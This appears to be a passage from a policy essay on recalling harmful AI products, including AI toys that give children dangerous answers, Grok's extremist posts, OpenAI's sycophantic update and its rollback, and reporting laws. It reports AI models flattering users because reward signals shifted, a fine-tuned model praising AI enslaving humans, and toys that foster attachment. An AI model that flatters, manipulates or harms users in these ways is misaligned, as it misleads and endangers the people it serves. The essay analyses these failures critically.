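Toys are harder to trace because toy companies often use models supplied by other companies. When PIRG criticized a talking rabbit from the company Alilo in 2025, OpenAI said it had seen no activity from Alilo's domain and was investigating (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). The rabbit may have used an OpenAI model through another company, or not used one at all. In March 2026, PIRG concluded that leading AI companies did little to check how developers used their models (Landymore, *Children's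 Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*). If a supplier found that one version of its model gave children dangerous answers, it might be unable to list the toys that used it.

### Stopping the supply

Switching off a hosted model is easy, but companies don't always switch off all of it. xAI stopped Grok from replying on X, but people could still talk to it privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. FoloToy stopped selling its Kumma bear, but that didn't affect the bears already in children's homes. OpenAI's suspension could have stopped those bears from talking, but FoloToy says its toys don't rely on a single model supplier by default.

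A year later, the response to an AI toy came largely from retailers. In November 2026, NBC News found that the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat sold for children as young as three, would describe rape and executions in historical atrocities. *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online stores. Amazon kept selling the cat at first. On 23 November, more than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys, according to *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (Verghese, 2026), an announcement from the children's advocacy group Fairplay.

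By early December, Amazon had removed dozens of toys and was requiring AI toy brands to get approval before selling. Ulanoff (2026) likened the new checks to those for fire extinguishers and life jackets in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*. Giella (2026) reported in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that eBay had not done the same.

The retailers moved quickly because they didn't have to prove a defect. But Amazon hasn't explained how it will approve toys, and it removed Miko's toys along with Alilo's, even though PIRG had found that the Miko 3 robot had improved. A toy company has less reason to fix its product if retailers may remove it anyway. Sellers can also try to get around the checks. The coalition found listings that promoted toys for three-year-olds but gave the official age range as 16 to 18.

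A New York law signed on 24 November imposes a five-year moratorium, starting in February 2027, on certain chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under. Like California's SB 867, the moratorium doesn't depend on finding a defect in any particular toy.

### The government forces a withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the US government forced two AI models off the market without using product-safety law. The Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what American companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Mythos 5 and its recently released public version, Claude Fable 5. PYMNTS attributed the move to potential security concerns, and the Brennan Center (2026) called it a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

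This may have looked like a recall to Fable 5 users, but export controls are very different from recall law. They can apply to products that work perfectly, such as a chip that could guide a missile, so the Commerce Department didn't have to find that either model was defective or likely to injure a consumer. The controls gave users no right to a repair or refund, and the models could return without anyone showing publicly that a hazard was gone. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules on public comment and judicial review. By contrast, a company facing a CPSC recall order normally gets a hearing first and can challenge the order in court.

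The administration's wider policy is also hard to examine from outside. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. Officials finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that the public still doesn't know which models it covers. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. Heath's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion instead of ordinary rulemaking. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approval system "almost vibes-based".

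The best defense of the withdrawal is that months of hearings might come too late if a model could help people carry out cyberattacks. But a government can move quickly and still explain its reasons to a judge, as the CPSC already can when it asks a court to act against an imminent hazard.

### Warning people who have already followed the advice

OpenAI expected users to notice little difference after the April 2025 update, so it didn't announce it. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes. It published two accounts of what went wrong but didn't advise users in either one to reconsider what ChatGPT had told them that weekend.

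A recall notice for a toaster tells people to stop using it. By the time OpenAI published its explanations of the incident, nobody could use the faulty version, but some users might still have been acting on its encouragement to quit a job or stop taking a medicine. They needed to be told that the advice may have been bad. OpenAI could have messaged every account active while that version was in use, but most of those hundreds of millions of people had received only excessive praise, and a warning might have led them to ignore the next one. It could instead have searched for conversations about medicines and warned those users, though this would have intruded somewhat on their privacy.

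The coalition asked Amazon and eBay to warn families who had already bought AI toys and to offer them refunds. Amazon is well placed to do this because it knows who ordered the toys, though the parent who needs the warning may have received the toy as a gift. The statement that Giella quotes mentions the new approval rule but not warnings or refunds.

### Repairs that change something else

The quickest remedy is to restore the previous version, whose behavior the company has already observed. But that version may also have serious faults. Adam Raine, whose parents blame GPT-4o for his death, died about two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update, so the rollback returned users to a version probably much like the one he had used.

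A company can also change the model's instructions. To find the cause of Grok's posts, xAI ran ablations, experiments in which engineers remove parts of a system to see what changes. xAI identified three lines of the instructions, one of which told Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. An inspector who read that line would probably have seen nothing dangerous in it, so finding the fault took experiments even though it was written in plain English.

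Retraining can address deeper problems, but it may also disturb behavior that was fine. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

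A simplified example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply above a flattering one, but users prefer the flattering one.

| Reply | Main signal | User ratings | Total if the main signal counts for 80% | Total if it counts for 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favors honesty at 80% but flattery at 50%, even though both signals still measure the same things. A repair that adds a new signal, for example to make a model more cautious about drugs, risks a similar shift in behavior unrelated to drugs.

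Retraining a model can have strange side effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. When asked questions unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice and praised the idea of AI enslaving humans. The researchers chose bad training data, which a company repairing a model would not do, but their result still suggests that anyone who retrains a model to fix one fault should test for much more than that fault.

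A filter outside the model avoids some of this. FoloToy added its new rules through its cloud system, so they could reach bears it had already sold. PIRG found Kumma "better behaved" when it retested the bear in December 2025, and in the 2026 tests Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the 2025 tests, but a year later its rabbit still gave sexually explicit answers and told a researcher where families keep plastic bags. PIRG concluded that "whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient".

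None of these remedies affects a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded. Paul Roetzer, who runs the Marketing AI Institute, said of the GPT-4o rollback that nobody could have rolled back an open-source model. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, can publish a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one, but people can keep using the copies they have. Many recalled cars also go unrepaired, but people can duplicate a leftover copy of a model for any number of new users.

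According to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), the new federal framework exempts open models from US companies, so it doesn't address their recall. A product-safety regulator could still order a toy company to stop using such a model, provided the law covers what toys say.

### Taking away a model that people rely on

A recall can hurt users who depend on the product. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested immediately, and some wrote as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model to paying subscribers within days, and Sam Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake.

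OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so that share could have been hundreds of thousands of people.

In February 2023, the maker of the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role-play. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that the change led users to feel their companion was no longer the same being, and that this feeling predicted mourning. The protests over GPT-4o are weaker evidence because they came from people who chose to post. They show that some users were distressed, but not how many or for how long.

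This distress can support arguments both for and against a recall. It is a harm caused by removing the model, but it may also be a sign of the dependence that makes the model dangerous. The users hurt most by a sudden removal could have the strongest reason to stop using the model. Doctors face a similar problem with some sedatives, which they reduce gradually because stopping at once can be dangerous. Character.AI did something like this before it ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025. It first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit over several weeks. Gradual withdrawal suits products that users depend on, but it would make little sense for a toy that tells children where to find knives.

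Model suppliers sell developers access to dated versions that stay the same, so that a program tested in March still works in June. If a supplier discovers a hazard in one of these versions, withdrawing it overnight may break the programs built on it, but leaving it available keeps the hazard in all of them. Suppliers usually announce retirements months ahead, which is sensible for an outdated model but too slow for a dangerous one. A supplier could require toy companies to switch at once and give accounting firms longer, but it would need to know which customers make toys.

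### Showing that the fix worked

Carmakers report a recall's completion rate, which is the share of recalled cars that have been repaired. A regulator would learn almost nothing from this rate for a hosted model, because every user gets the new version. The regulator needs to know how often that version still fails.

Under a standard rule, testers who see no failures in n independent conversations can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 100 conversations with a talking bear without a failure, the rate could still be nearly 3%. At that rate, a child who talked to the bear 20 times a day might hear about four dangerous answers a week. To show that the rate was below 1 in 200,000, testers would need about 600,000 conversations without a failure.

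PIRG's researchers can't hold 600,000 conversations. Software that imitates children could, but the results would apply only to children who talk like the software, and a program might miss an odd turn that a researcher would recognize. PIRG's finding about Kumma is encouraging because the fix still worked a year later and in the long chats where other toys failed, but it doesn't show that dangerous answers have become rare enough for small children.

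Some signs of dependence are easier to test than dependence itself. PIRG's researchers reported that the Miko 3 was less likely than before to protest when they ended a conversation. A regulator could count such protests before and after a repair, but the count would not show whether children had become less attached, because a robot can create attachment without protesting when a child leaves. Common Sense Media (2026) found that the Miko 3 and two other toys had features that create emotional attachment in young children.

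A successful test can also become out of date. In May 2025, two months before the "MechaHitler" posts, Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and promised checks to prevent unreviewed changes. After the July failure, members of Congress asked what those checks had been (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). xAI also responded by publishing Grok's new instructions, which helps outsiders, but it had already been publishing instructions before July. A regulator that wanted a lasting correction would have to make the company repeat the tests whenever it changed the model, the instructions or the filters.

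### Proposals for reporting and recall

Several recent laws require companies to report failures of AI models, but most were written mainly for catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, allows 72 hours. Neither law would require a company to report a toy that tells a child where to find knives.

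A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 comes closer to a power over supply. It would bar companies from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. It too addresses very large risks.

The proposals for toys are more like an ordinary recall. In December 2025, Blumenthal and Senator Marsha Blackburn asked six toy companies for the results of any independent testing, and whether their toys pressured children to keep talking. Fairplay and dozens of other groups then asked the companies to publish their answers (Fairplay, 2025). The coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay in November 2026 went further. It wanted the retailers to warn families, offer refunds and stop selling the toys until independent tests showed that they were safe. These steps would amount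 to nearly a full recall, with retailers acting in place of the regulator.

One objection to mandatory reporting is that it would produce too many reports. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users gives many strange replies every day, and the CPSC's test, whether a defect "could" create a substantial hazard, might cover thousands of them. Lawmakers could limit the duty to serious injuries and to dangerous replies that the company can reproduce. That rule would have covered Kumma's answers about matches and knives, if testers could reproduce them, but not every complaint about a rude reply.

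Companies might also become less candid. OpenAI voluntarily published a detailed account of its mistakes, which a lawyer suing the company could use against it. If every such account went to a regulator, companies might investigate less or write more vaguely. The CPSC's rules partly address this problem. A company can report a possible hazard while denying that its product is defective, and the agency generally keeps the report confidential at first. The same protections for AI companies would encourage reports, but users would wait longer to learn about a problem.

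The constitutional objection applies mostly to orders that would take a model away. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether a model's weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court described some of these protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. A censor could hold back a film only briefly before going to court, where the censor had to prove that the film wasn't protected speech. A recall law for models could work the same way, with a short emergency order followed by a prompt hearing where the agency must prove the danger. A regulator might prefer this to the CPSC's slower procedure.
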